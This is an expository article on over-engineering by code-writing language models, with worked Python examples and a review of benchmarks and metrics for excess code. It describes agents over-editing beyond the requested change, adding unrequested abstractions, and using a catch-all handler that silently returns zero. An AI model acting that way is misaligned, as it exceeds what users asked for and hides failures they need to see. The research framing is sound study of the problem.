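# Verbosity, needless abstraction and over-engineering in code written by language models

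## What counts as more code than a task needs

Language models often write more code than a task needs. The excess includes long solutions where short ones would do, classes and settings that nobody requested, checks for situations that cannot arise, and comments that repeat the line below them. Programmers use the term over-engineering for building more structure, generality or protection than the task and its foreseeable changes require. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of its Claude models, says that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tend to overengineer by adding extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility that the user didn't ask for.

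A small request makes the problem concrete. Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that returns the total of one column of a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the cells and column names in the top row. This answer works:

```python
import csv

def column_total(path, column):
    with open(path, newline="", encoding="utf-8") as f:
        rows = csv.DictReader(f)
        values = [float(row[column]) for row in rows]
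    return sum(values)
```

So does this one:

```python
import csv
from abc import ABC, abstractmethod
from dataclasses import dataclass

# Settings for the loader
@dataclass
class LoaderSettings:
    # The character between cells
    delimiter: str = ","
    # The encoding of the file
    encoding: str = "utf-8"

# Abstract base class for loaders
class BaseLoader(ABC):
    @abstractmethod
    def load(self, path):
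        ...

# Loader for CSV files
class CsvLoader(BaseLoader):
    def __init__(self, settings):
        # Store the settings
        self.settings = settings

    # Load the rows
    def load(self, path):
        # Open the file
        with open(path, newline="", encoding=self.settings.encoding) as f:
            # Return the rows as a list
            return list(csv.DictReader(f, delimiter=self.settings.delimiter))

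# Factory that creates loaders
class LoaderFactory:
    @staticmethod
    def create(kind, settings):
        # Check whether the kind is CSV
        if kind == "csv":
            return CsvLoader(settings)
        # Raise an error for any other kind
        raise ValueError(f"Unknown loader: {kind}")

# Return the total of a column
def column_total(path, column):
    try:
        # Create the settings
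        settings = LoaderSettings()
        # Create the loader
        loader = LoaderFactory.create("csv", settings)
        # Load the rows
        rows = loader.load(path)
        # Return the sum of the column
        return sum(float(row[column]) for row in rows)
    # Handle any error
    except Exception:
        # Return zero
        return 0
```

The two functions return the same total for any well-formed file. Not counting blank lines, the short version has six lines and the long one has fifty. The extra forty-four lines fall into a few groups.

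| Part of the long version | What it does | Kind of excess |
|---|---|---|
| `LoaderSettings` | Holds two options that no caller can change, because `column_total` always uses the defaults | Needless abstraction |
| `BaseLoader` | Sets a template for all loaders, of which there is one | Needless abstraction |
| `LoaderFactory` | Chooses a loader from a list of one | Needless abstraction |
| `raise ValueError` | Guards against a kind of loader that the only caller never requests | Excess defensive code |
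| `except Exception` | Turns every failure into a total of zero | Excess defensive code |
| Nineteen comments | Repeat the code in English | Narrating comments |

### Five kinds of excess

Verbosity means using more lines or tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) than an equally clear solution with the same behaviour would need. The definition requires equal clarity because a programmer could squeeze six clear lines into two that are harder to read. Code can be verbose without any classes, checks or comments, for instance when it loops over rows with a manual counter and names every intermediate value. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) score this kind of padding separately from tangled structure in *SlopCodeBench*, a test of how agents' code changes as they keep extending it. They argue that code can grow wordier while its complexity stays spread out, and that complexity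 can build up in one function while the program hardly grows.

A needless abstraction is a class, layer, interface or setting with only one use and no stated reason to expect another. It can make code harder to understand even if it adds few lines. O'Reilly's *Rule 4. Generalization Takes Three Examples* compares a function that finds signs by colour, which anyone can use immediately, with a general one that accepts a query object and supports three ways of searching. A programmer has to read the general function's code to learn whether the conditions combine as "and" or "or", and that an empty query matches every sign.

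Defensive code consists of checks, fallbacks and exception handlers that guard against bad input or failure. Much of it is good practice, but it is excess when the failure cannot occur at that line or when the guard hides a failure that someone needed to see. Anthropic advises validating at the system's boundaries, where user input and outside data come in, and trusting the program's own code elsewhere. By that rule, a check on the contents of the CSV file may be justified, but the check on the loader's kind is not. The catch-all handler is excess because it hides failures. If one cell in ten thousand is blank, the function reports a total of zero. Adding that handler to the short version would take only three lines and introduce no other fault.

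A narrating comment restates what the next line plainly does. Google's code review guide, *What to look for in a code review*, recommends comments that explain why code exists rather than what it does, with exceptions for regular expressions and complicated algorithms. It treats descriptions of whole functions or classes separately, since a reader may want to know their purpose and behaviour without reading the code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) classifies comment problems separately from complexity. Among the less readable snippets, excessive complexity was the most frequent fault in the models' code, followed by redundant comments, whereas the human code more often lacked comments.

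Over-editing means changing more of an existing program than the requested change requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a function with a one-line boundary error. Changing that line was enough to pass all five tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the same tests after deleting five lines and inserting sixty, which added input validation, type conversion, handling of missing values and resampling of a curve. Over-editing doesn't always add lines. Suppose the six-line function is in use and someone asks for it to read files with semicolons between the cells, which takes one extra argument. A model that adds the argument but also renames the variables and swaps one CSV reader for another has over-edited, although the file is as short as before.

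Different kinds of excess code often appear in the same change, but not always. Zhu and colleagues collected 530 repairs that passed their tests but changed far more than the bug required, and used a model to sort the excess changes into overlapping categories. Of these repairs, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks and 63.2% rewrote how data moved through the code. About a third therefore added no broad checks or fallbacks.

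### Older names for the same faults

Engineers had names for most of this before language models wrote code. Speculative generality means building for variations that someone guesses will come. XP123's *Speculative Generality* gives the example of a team that wrote an interface, an abstract class and a concrete class for every class in its program, in case anyone wanted to extend it someday. "You aren't gonna need it", or yagni, is a rule against building a capability now because you presume the software will need it later. It comes from Extreme Programming, a method of the late 1990s that favours simple designs and frequent revision. Gold-plating, a term from project management, means adding features or polish beyond what the customer requested.

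Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, explains why building a feature before it is needed can be a mistake even when the team correctly predicts the need. If the need never comes, the team has wasted the work of building the feature. If the need does come, the team has still delayed something more urgent, and everyone who worked on the program in the meantime had to work around the extra code. The team may also find that it built the right feature the wrong way and must repair it. For the same reasons, Fowler considers any abstraction "presumed guilty" if it makes the code harder to understand for today's requirements.

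Models greatly reduce the work of building code before it is needed, but Kent Beck, who coined the phrase, thinks yagni still applies. *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About* recounts Beck's surprise that a model did not understand the rule, then presents a restatement that he had a model write for other models to learn from. According to the restatement, adding structure early commits a team before it knows what shape it needs and makes it spend money before it sees any return, even if a model can generate a loader factory in seconds. The point about commitment seems right. The extra code also remains a burden for as long as people or models have to read it.

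### How a code model is made

The cause of the habit is harder to identify, and the possible explanations involve different stages of a model's development. Laboratories follow the same general process, though the details differ.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, including public source code. This teaches it what code usually looks like, but not which parts of that code anyone needed. Some people therefore suspect that models over-engineer because much of the code they imitate is over-engineered.

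Developers then train the model to be useful to people, usually by showing it example answers and then asking human raters to compare pairs of answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices, and developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater who glances at the two CSV functions could easily think the long one was written more carefully.

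Reinforcement learning on tests replaces the rater with a program. The model attempts a task many times and gets a reward for each attempt that passes automated tests. It often cannot see the tests, so adding a check for an odd case may help it pass and rarely reduces its reward. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a small scale with Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, which wrote sixteen repairs for each broken program. When the reward counted only correctness, successful repairs exceeded the smallest known repair by an average of 0.189, on a scale based on the share of the function's tokens that changed. When the reward also penalized size, the excess fell to 0.050. The experiment used one small model and artificial bugs, so it cannot establish what happened inside commercial systems, but it does show that a model rewarded only for correctness can make larger changes than necessary.

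Finally, people use the model inside a coding agent, software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands over many steps until it considers the task done. Anthropic's *Best practices*, for its own agent Claude Code, describes users who state what they want and then watch, redirect or walk away. The agent can add code because it has standing instructions of its own, which may conflict with the user's, and because it works by trial and error. *TRIM* (2026) traces surplus changes to agents that edit and test until something passes, leaving their exploratory edits in the patch, the set of line changes that they submit. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) suggests that this is not the main source, since cutting patches off when the agent's own tests first passed only shrank them from 7,419 separate pieces of code to 7,269.

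### The same fifty lines in three places

The definitions all depend on what a task "needs", which changes with the setting. The long CSV function might, for example, be a throwaway script for an analyst who wants one number from one file this afternoon. In that case all the classes and comments are surplus, and arguably so is wrapping the code in a function. A crash is the best error handling, because the analyst is there to read the message.

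In a public library, people will call the function on files its developers never see. Spreadsheets in much of Europe separate cells with semicolons, so a delimiter setting is useful if callers can change it, but the fifty-line version doesn't let them. The abstract loader is justified if the library invites users to write loaders for other formats. SourceMaking's *Speculative Generality* makes an exception for frameworks, which can reasonably contain code that only their users need. Documentation is also more useful in a library. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose instructions press for minimal code but still require full documentation on public methods. A library also justifies more planning. On Fowler's account, yagni works only where code is easy to change, and a published function is not, because other people's programs depend on it. The factory, the handler and the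 nineteen comments are still unnecessary, even in a library.

If the column holds payments and the file comes from a bank, outside the system, the six-line version is no longer enough. It stores amounts as binary floating-point numbers, which cannot exactly represent most amounts that include cents. It would also accept a cell containing the text "nan" (not a number) and return that as the total. A payment system should use exact decimal arithmetic and reject such a cell with a message naming the row. The long version does neither, and its handler makes matters worse by returning zero, which looks like a legitimate total when nothing is owed. Its fifty lines include code the task doesn't need but still lack these protections, so length is a poor guide to how safe a program is.

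The likely future of a task matters as much as its present setting, and it is harder to predict. Orlanski and colleagues have agents build a source code search tool in five stages. The first covers only Python files, the next adds JavaScript and C++, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout has to rewrite it each time the list of languages grows, while one that builds an extensible parser interface does not. But the agent sees only the current stage, so an interface that looks like speculative generality at the first stage can prove to be good design by the last. Fowler grants that yagni sometimes leads to a laborious change that earlier work would have avoided, but he thinks such cases are rare. He puts the odds that a team is building an unnecessary feature at two-thirds, based on Microsoft's finding that only a third of the features it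 studied improved the measures they were meant to improve. That finding concerns product features, so it is weak evidence about how often an internal interface proves useful.

What counts as too much code also depends on the codebase and the request. Claude Code's standing instructions used to tell the model to write no comments by default. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that the company dropped this rule because it was wrong for some very complex code and for users with other preferences. Newer models are now told to match the comment density of the surrounding code. Requests differ too. Anthropic's general prompting guide includes one sample instruction that forbids designing for hypothetical future requirements and another that asks for a "robust, maintainable, and extendable" solution. A settings class might satisfy the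 second instruction but violate the first.

A figure for excess code therefore means little without a stated baseline, and researchers have chosen different ones. Zhu and colleagues planted each bug themselves, so they knew the smallest repair. Orlanski and colleagues compared agents' programs with 473 open-source projects. *TRIM* and *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* count as excess whatever can be removed from a patch without breaking the tests. By that baseline, the payment system's check for a "nan" cell would be excess unless a test file contained such a cell.

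## How excess code is measured and against what baseline

### Counting lines and branches

The simplest measure is a count of lines, but the result depends on which lines are counted. The fifty-line CSV function is 8.3 times as long as the six-line one, or 5.2 times as long without its nineteen comments. Programmers usually report source lines of code (SLOC), which leave out blank lines and comments. The share of lines left out varies between models. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) profiles models' solutions to programming problems at three levels of difficulty. On the easy ones, OpenAI's o3 wrote about 29 comment lines and 32 blank lines for every 100 source lines, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote 12 blank lines and almost no comments. For the same number of source lines, o3's files could be about 1.4 times as long as DeepSeek-R1-0528's.

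A token count doesn't depend on layout and is closer than a line count to what users pay for, but comments and long variable names still add to it. Neither measure separates code that the task needs from code that it doesn't. For example, a necessary check for a bad cell in a payment system adds to both counts, as does an unneeded loader factory.

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. A tool represents the function as a graph, with a node for each block of statements and an edge for each possible transition between blocks, then computes edges minus nodes plus two. A graph with 11 edges and 10 nodes, like the example in *The Correlation among Software Complexity Metrics with Case Study* (2014), has a complexity of 3. Counting the decision points and adding one gives the same answer. The usual advice is to keep each function below 10. The measure ignores nesting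 and the length of straight-line code, so 10,000 statements in a row score the same as one. Cognitive complexity, which *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) uses alongside it, adds weight for nested branches because people find them harder to follow.

Measuring complexity may add little information beyond a line count. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) found about one decision for every four executable lines in a long-lived software library, with an adjusted R² of 0.925, and described the two measures as almost interchangeable. The R² is probably inflated because the regression was forced through zero, which usually raises it. The library was also mature code, and the relationship can easily fail in padded code.

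Researchers often divide complexity by length to compare programs of different sizes, but padding then improves the score. Complexity here is the number of functions plus one for each loop, branch and exception handler. The short CSV function has a complexity of 2, and the functions in the long version total 8. Per 100 source lines, the short version scores 33 and the long one 26, so the long version looks simpler. It also looks simpler per function, averaging 1.6 against 2, because three of its five functions contain no decisions. *Beyond Functional Correctness* warns against treating such normalized figures as replacements for the raw ones.

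### Verbosity and structural erosion

Because Orlanski and colleagues score padding separately from tangled structure, they rejected composite scores such as the Maintainability Index, which blends several traditional measures into one number. SlopCodeBench instead uses two formulas, which the researchers can apply at every stage of a growing program:

```
verbosity = lines that are clones or break a rule ÷ all lines

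mass of a function = CC × √SLOC
erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions
```

CC stands for cyclomatic complexity. A clone is a block whose structure duplicates other code in the program. The rules are 137 patterns for ast-grep, a tool that searches code by its syntax rather than its text. A line counts only once, even if it breaks several rules or is also part of a clone. If a 200-line program has 40 lines that break rules and 30 that are in clones, and 10 of those lines are both, its verbosity is 60/200, or 0.30.

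For erosion, suppose a program has five functions. One has a CC of 12 and 100 lines, so its mass is 12 × √100 = 120. The other four each have a CC of 3 and 16 lines, so each has a mass of 3 × √16 = 12. The total is 168 and only the large function is above the cutoff, so erosion is 120/168, or about 0.71. The square root keeps length from dominating; without it, the large function would account for about 86% of the total.

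Because of the cutoff, removing two branches from the large function lowers its CC to 10 and the program's erosion from 0.71 to zero. Splitting the function in half has the same effect, whether or not the halves make sense on their own. The fifty-line CSV program also scores zero, since none of its functions has a CC above 3. Erosion therefore doesn't measure needless abstraction, and an agent could lower its score by scattering logic across trivial helpers.

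Orlanski and colleagues tested nine versions of the formula, with cutoffs of 8, 10 and 12 and three ways of weighting length. In all nine, erosion barely predicted whether the agent would pass the next stage's tests, and it predicted the cost of that stage only weakly. The published version had a correlation of 0.17 with cost, against 0.50 for a plain line count. An agent has to read more of a longer program even if every line is necessary, so the higher correlation doesn't make line count a better measure of quality. But the weak results for erosion mean that the case for using it rests much more on the judgement that large, branching functions are bad design than on any demonstrated effect on the agent's later work.

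The rules behind the verbosity score will tend to flag more faults in agents' code than in people's, even if people waste just as many lines in ways the rules don't cover. The researchers drew the rules from verbose code they had observed, accepted good practice, and patterns that people often complain about on social media. Those complaints are largely about AI, and the researchers' stated aim was to catch wasteful patterns that agents produce.

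Some of the paper's choices are also debatable. It prints a loop from an agent's code search tool as an example of verbose code. It criticizes the loop for using a list comprehension instead of `filter`, checking for empty lists, and defining variables that are used only once. Many Python programmers prefer the comprehension. One of the empty-list checks avoids opening files in languages that no search rule covers. A variable used only once can still have a name that tells the reader what the value is.

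The measure is still useful despite this concern. Orlanski and colleagues ran the same rules on human projects, and the clone half of the score doesn't depend on the rules. Clones also account for nearly all the growth in verbosity as agents extend their programs, since the density of rule violations rose by only 0.3%. The rules could therefore distort the comparison between agents and people at any one moment, but they have little effect on the finding that agents' code gets worse. Programmers could settle whether the rules distort this comparison by marking wasteful lines in a mixture of human and agent code without knowing which was which.

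### The size of a patch

When a model changes an existing program, researchers can compare its patch with the one the project's developers merged. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) divides the number of characters in the agent's patch by the number in the developers' patch and calls the result the bloat ratio. The ratio covers only tasks the agent solved, since a failed patch may be short because it is incomplete.

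An average of such ratios can mislead when a few patches are very long. If an agent's patches have ratios of 1, 1 and 7, the average is 3, although two of the three match the developers' length. The paper therefore also reports the share of patches with a ratio above 1.5, which would be one in three here. That share was above 15% for every model, so a handful of extreme patches can't explain the high averages, but a model's typical patch could still be an ordinary length.

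The ratio also depends on which edits count, and it is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing whether tests are included. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 Python tasks from real projects, keeps the developers' tests separate from their fix. If a developer fixed a bug in 10 lines and wrote 30 lines of tests, an agent that makes the same fix and adds 14 lines of tests gets a ratio of 2.4 against the fix alone, even though it wrote less than the developer did. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* reports that the median model on this benchmark changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' fix when all edits counted, 1.09 times as many outside test files, and 0.86 times as many in code alone.

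### Distance from a known fix

Zhu and colleagues took correct solutions from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with tests, and planted bugs by making one or two small changes to each, such as turning `<` into `<=` or shifting an index by one. They kept only the functions that then failed their tests, which left 400 tasks. Half of the known fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

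Their measure uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another:

```
d(X, Y) = token edits between X and Y ÷ tokens in the longer of the two
excess  = d(model's repair, broken function) − d(known fix, broken function)
```

Suppose the broken function has 100 tokens and the known fix replaces two of them, a distance of 0.02. If a model makes the same fix and also inserts 60 tokens of validation, its distance is 62/160, or 0.39, and its excess is about 0.37. Because the distance is divided by the length of the longer version, the score can never reach 1, and it differs little between very large additions. Inserting 900 tokens gives an excess of 0.88, and inserting 1,900 gives 0.93.

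Zhu and colleagues checked the measure by having three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where most of the developers preferred one patch, excess distance matched their choice of the easier patch to review 95% of the time, and of the patch more faithful to the original 97% of the time. Added cognitive complexity matched their choices only about 70% of the time. A high score is good evidence of over-editing, but it can also come from a valid alternative fix. In a separate audit of 100 repairs with high excess, the annotator judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and four were unclear.

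The known fix isn't always the smallest. One model that the researchers had trained on minimal repairs changed fewer tokens than the known fix in 21% of its correct repairs of unfamiliar kinds of bug. The comparison also strips out comments, so a model could comment on every line of the function without changing its score. The method only works where someone has planted a small bug, because a request for a new feature has no single smallest answer to compare against.

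### Removing pieces and rerunning the tests

Necessity precision doesn't require a smallest answer. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* splits a successful patch into pieces, each an unbroken block of changed lines in one file. For each piece, the researchers restore the original lines, leave the rest of the patch in place and rerun the task's tests. A piece is needed if the tests fail without it:

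```
necessity precision = pieces whose removal makes the tests fail ÷ all pieces
```

Suppose a patch to a date parser has ten pieces of code. Removing any one of seven pieces makes a test fail. The tests still pass without the other three, which are a log message, a check on the input's type, and a second guard against an empty string. The patch's necessity precision is therefore 0.7. The published comparisons with developers count only code, not tests, because the benchmark replaces the agent's test files before grading, so grading can't show whether the agent's tests were needed.

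This measure finds loose additions such as the log message but often misses needless abstraction. If an agent puts the fifty-line CSV program in a new file, the whole file counts as one piece. Removing it breaks everything, so the patch scores a perfect 1. If the agent instead adds the factory to an existing file and calls it from somewhere else, removing the factory breaks the call and removing the call can break the feature, so both count as needed. The opposite error occurs when two guards protect against the same failure. The tests still pass when either guard is removed alone, so both count as unneeded, although the program needs one of them.

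CanItEdit, a set of 105 Python editing tasks, uses a related method that takes less computation. Its ExcessCode score counts changed lines that the tests never run. This is a weaker standard than checking whether each line is needed, because an unnecessary line, such as the log message, can still run. Any method based on tests also depends on how thorough the tests are. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) audited EDIT-Bench, a set of 108 editing tasks from developers' everyday work, and found a median of four tests per task. Among the test suites that ran less than three-quarters of the edited lines, 59% would not have detected extra changes outside the part of the program that the user wanted edited.

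Developers' own patches show how far weak tests can distort necessity precision. Maintainers accepted these patches, so it is unlikely that much of the code was pointless. Yet on SWE-bench Verified, 434 of the developers' 1,317 pieces of code (33%) counted as unneeded when judged by the task tests alone. For each of these pieces, the researchers then had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, write short scripts that called the changed code. They ran the scripts with the piece, without it, and on the developers' version. A piece now counted as needed if removing it made the tests fail or moved the program's behaviour away from that of the developers' version. The paper reports that only 3% of the developers' pieces still counted as unneeded.

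The 33% and 3% figures appear to be different kinds of average. The stronger check reclassified 363 of the 434 pieces, leaving 71 of 1,317, or about 5%. The 3% matches the average of the per-patch scores, which rose from 0.864 to 0.970. Averaged the same way, the figure for the tests alone is 14%, not 33%.

The pooled share and the per-patch average differ because half of the developers' patches have only one piece of code. Removing that piece leaves the bug in place, so these patches score 1 by definition. For example, if two patches have one piece each and a third has ten, six of them unneeded, pooling the pieces gives 6 unneeded out of 12, or 50%. Averaging the patch scores of 1, 1 and 0.4 gives 0.8, which implies that only 20% of the code is unneeded. Without the single-piece patches, the developers' average under the task tests falls from 0.864 to 0.729. A per-patch average describes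 a typical patch reasonably well, but it hides most of the excess in large ones.

The stronger check also favours developers, because it uses the behaviour of their code as the standard. A developer's extra safeguard counts as needed if it changes what the program does, while an agent's equally sensible safeguard counts as unneeded if the developer didn't write one. Agents' code scored 2.3 points better than developers' under the task tests and 4.5 points worse under the stronger check. When any change in behaviour counted as needed, agents were ahead again by 0.8 points. Gaps this small reflect the choice of check more than who writes leaner code.

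### Labels from a model judge

Researchers often ask a model to classify extra lines as defensive checks, unrequested features or rewrites, because no formula can do so. In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 drew up the categories and then labelled the 530 oversized repairs without seeing which model had written each one. It later reviewed thousands of other working repairs and gave no label to 98.3% of those no larger than the known fix, which suggests that it wasn't labelling repairs indiscriminately.

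To test the labels, the researchers had five models, each from a different company, label the same 500 repairs. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.90 for added features, such as unrequested plots, but 0.40 for changes to what a function returns or modifies. The labels for those changes are too unreliable to support precise percentages.

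Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, two models judged whether 80 pieces of code were required or over-edited. They agreed on 72, or 90%, but kappa was only 0.63, because most pieces fell into one category and chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement. The researchers prepared the same pieces for people to label but left that step for later. Agreement between models can't replace human labels, since models may share preferences in code that programmers don't have.

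### What each baseline makes look excessive

The choice of baseline affects which habits look like faults.

| Baseline | What tends to look excessive |
|---|---|
| Contest solutions | Comments, descriptive names, helper functions and input checks |
| Developer patches | Tests and documentation, if the baseline omits them, and any behaviour the developers didn't add |
| Mature repositories | Large functions and repeated code, including in programs that are new or small |
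| A constructed minimal fix | Any rewrite, including a sensible one |

People write contest solutions quickly, for a judge that checks only the output. The problem statement guarantees the input format and nobody will maintain the code, so even good professional code looks bloated beside contest code. Problem difficulty also affects the comparison. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) compared code smells, which are patterns that suggest poor design, in model and human solutions. Smells increased with task complexity in both groups, with a correlation above 0.9 for cyclomatic complexity. Comparing models' answers to hard problems with people's answers to easy ones would therefore make the models look worse than they are. The study found no clear link between difficulty and the gap between models and people, which makes comparisons on matched tasks more trustworthy.

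Developer patches are a more natural standard for repairs, but their quality as a baseline varies. On SWE-bench Verified, the developers' average necessity precision is 0.86. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks and much larger patches, it is about 0.49, because the hidden tests exercise less than half of the developers' code. Two OpenAI models scored about 0.60 on Pro, higher than the developers, although 0.60 would be the lowest score of any model on Verified. A low score on Pro may only reflect limited test coverage.

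Orlanski and colleagues' 473 repositories range from hobby projects to major frameworks, and the average scores hardly differ between those groups, so popularity doesn't seem to matter much. The kind of program might matter, though, because agents in SlopCodeBench write small tools and services from a specification, and such programs often need one function that reads the user's options and decides what to run, which concentrates complexity. Some of the verbosity in the baseline is also deliberate. Hugging Face's transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the average agent program, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Some recent commits in the repositories probably had help from AI, but the effect looks small, since the median verbosity was 0.155 before ChatGPT's release and 0.166 afterwards.

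Each stage in SlopCodeBench asks for a substantial new feature, whereas a commit in a real project may change one line. Comparing stages with commits would therefore make an agent's code seem to get worse faster than a project's, even if both declined equally for each feature added. A closer comparison would have people build the same 36 programs, stage by stage, from the same specifications.

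## Whole programs: are they longer and more complex than human ones?

Whether models write longer and more complex code than people depends on the size of the program. Models released up to 2024 usually wrote shorter functions than people did, though sometimes with more branching. Agents released since late 2025 built whole programs whose code was far more padded and tangled than that of established open-source projects. The best evidence on whole programs is SlopCodeBench, which measures the share of a program that is padded or tangled. It doesn't include human-written versions of the same programs, so it can't show how many lines a person would have needed.

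### Single functions

*What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models' answers to programming problems with the reference solutions, measuring only answers that passed every test. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 small Python problems, the models' code typically had fewer lines than the reference solutions but slightly higher cyclomatic complexity. Code from Anthropic's Claude 3, however, was both shorter and simpler, probably because the model called library functions instead of spelling out the logic.

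Code can be shorter and more complex at once if it packs the same decisions into fewer lines and then adds another. Both of these functions keep the positive numbers in a list:

```python
def positives(values):
    result = []
    for v in values:
        if v > 0:
            result.append(v)
    return result
```

```python
def positives(values):
    if not values:
        return []
    return [v for v in values if v > 0]
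```

The first has six lines and a complexity of 3: one for the function, one for the loop and one for the condition. The second has four lines and a complexity of 4, because its last line contains the same loop and condition, and it also checks for an empty list. The check is unnecessary, since the last line would return an empty list anyway. Dou and colleagues did not report which constructs raised the complexity, so this is only one way it could have happened.

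The study left out failing answers, so the models can't have saved lines by skipping part of the task. But this also left out most of the hard problems. The models passed 64.8% of HumanEval+ on average, but only 9.4% of the competition problems in another benchmark. The reference solutions in HumanEval+ average 11 lines, which leaves little room for factories and settings classes like those in the long CSV program, so the result is weak evidence about larger tasks.

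Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, studied far more code and found a wider gap. They compared about 507,000 Python and Java functions from public GitHub projects with versions that three models wrote from the functions' descriptions. The human Python functions averaged 12.7 lines, excluding comments, and a complexity of 3.97. ChatGPT's averaged 6.9 lines and a complexity of 2.47, and those of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 4.5 lines and a complexity of 1.84. The Java results differed in the same direction.

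The models' functions were probably shorter largely because they did less. The models saw only a short description of each function, not the rest of the project. A programmer writing a function to "load the user's settings" would have known where the project kept them, what to do if the file was missing and which old formats still mattered. A model might open one file and return its contents. Cotroneo and colleagues didn't run the functions, so they couldn't check whether the human and model versions did the same job.

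Their own data suggest that many did not. Qwen2.5-Coder received each original function's signature, the line that names the function and lists its inputs, or arguments. Pylint, a program that checks Python code for likely faults, found 213,264 unused arguments in the model's 285,249 Python functions. The original programmers presumably needed most of those inputs. Cotroneo and colleagues warn that the code may be short because it handles errors and unusual cases poorly.

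Even these short answers contained some needless structure. The task was to write a function, but Pylint issued 64,279 warnings about classes with too few public methods in the Python code of DeepSeek-Coder, the third model. Some of those classes may have been replacements for missing ones, because many of the original functions were probably methods that the dataset's creators had cut out of a class.

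### Counts of bugs and code smells

Some studies find more likely faults in human code and others find more in model code, and the result often depends on how researchers count. Pylint reported 429,247 defects in the human-written Python functions studied by Cotroneo and colleagues, and 185,110 in ChatGPT's. Nearly half of the human total came from one rule, which flags code outside a class that uses the class's internal members. They attribute these warnings to common practice in open-source projects. Extracting a method from its class may also trigger the rule, because Pylint then cannot detect that the method belongs to the class.

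The human functions were also nearly twice as long, so they had more lines in which a fault could occur. Dividing the total defects by the number of lines gives about 11.8 defects per 100 lines for people and 9.4 for ChatGPT. Without the one rule, the figures are about 6.3 for people and 9.1 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's code therefore has fewer defects per line than human code only when that rule is counted, and the rule has little to do with the quality of the function.

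*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result for models. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved problems from APPS, a collection of coding exercises, interview questions and contest problems. The model was prompted in two ways, and a version of it was also trained on 240 sample questions and answers. SonarQube, a widely used code checker, then examined the three resulting sets of answers and a set of human solutions. The human solutions contained between 83% and 95% of all the bugs it found, depending on the difficulty of the problems. APPS lists several human solutions to each problem, so the human set may have contained more code, which would overstate the gap.

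When GPT-4o saw only the question, its answers had more code smells than the human solutions on introductory problems (about half of the smells found, against 22%) but fewer on competition problems (32% against 40%). Some of the faults in the human code reflect contest habits. For example, SonarQube gave its second-highest severity rating to a line that imported everything from a library the program never used, which is untidy but harmless in a contest program.

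Santa Molison and colleagues also ran 15 answers from each set. All the human solutions passed, but only eight of GPT-4o's answers to the bare question did. The specially trained version had by far the fewest smells on introductory and competition problems, but only seven of its 15 answers worked. When the prompt included sample solutions, GPT-4o got 13 right, but the samples seem to have been human solutions to the same question. The study therefore can't show that GPT-4o writes cleaner code than people when both versions work.

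*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* reached the opposite conclusion with 1,000 Java tasks, half from textbooks and half from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The human reference solutions broke an average of 19.4 rules each, while the averages for four models released between 2021 and 2023 ranged from 27.6 to 35.8. On average, the models' solutions had 73% more smells in individual statements and methods, such as duplicated code or overlong lines, and 21% more in the design of classes. The models did worst on encapsulation, which means hiding a class's data behind its methods, breaking 139% more rules than people did. They broke 17% fewer rules on regular expressions.

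Nineteen violations is a lot for a solution with two or three decisions, but the count is high because the rules also cover matters such as indentation, missing documentation and numbers without named constants. The count is per solution, so a longer answer tends to score worse even if each line is just as good. If a 40-line reference solution has 20 violations, a 60-line answer with the same density has 30, an increase of 50%. The reported increases range from 42% to 85%, so extra length could account for much of the difference, which would be evidence of verbosity but not of worse code line by line.

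Code checkers also raise false alarms. Li and colleagues, whose work the same paper summarizes, had two people review a sample of the issues that checkers flagged in the output of five coding assistants. Both reviewers confirmed only 62.7% of them, so counts of code smells are more useful for finding large differences than for ranking models whose scores are close.

### Programs that agents keep extending

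SlopCodeBench is closer to ordinary software work than these exercises. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 problems, including a password manager, a file backup scheduler and a tool that runs database queries on ordinary files. Each problem has three to eight stages, 196 in total. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and its code from the previous stage, but not its earlier conversation. An awkward design choice at the first stage therefore stays in the program unless the agent fixes it.

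The specifications describe only what the program must accept and return, so the agent decides how to organize its files, classes and functions. It never sees the tests. The researchers discarded problems that didn't test design decisions or that a leading agent could solve in one attempt. They ran 15 models from six companies, mostly in each company's own coding tool, with a limit of two hours per stage. In the standard prompt, they asked for a program that met the specification completely and added, "That is all you need to do."

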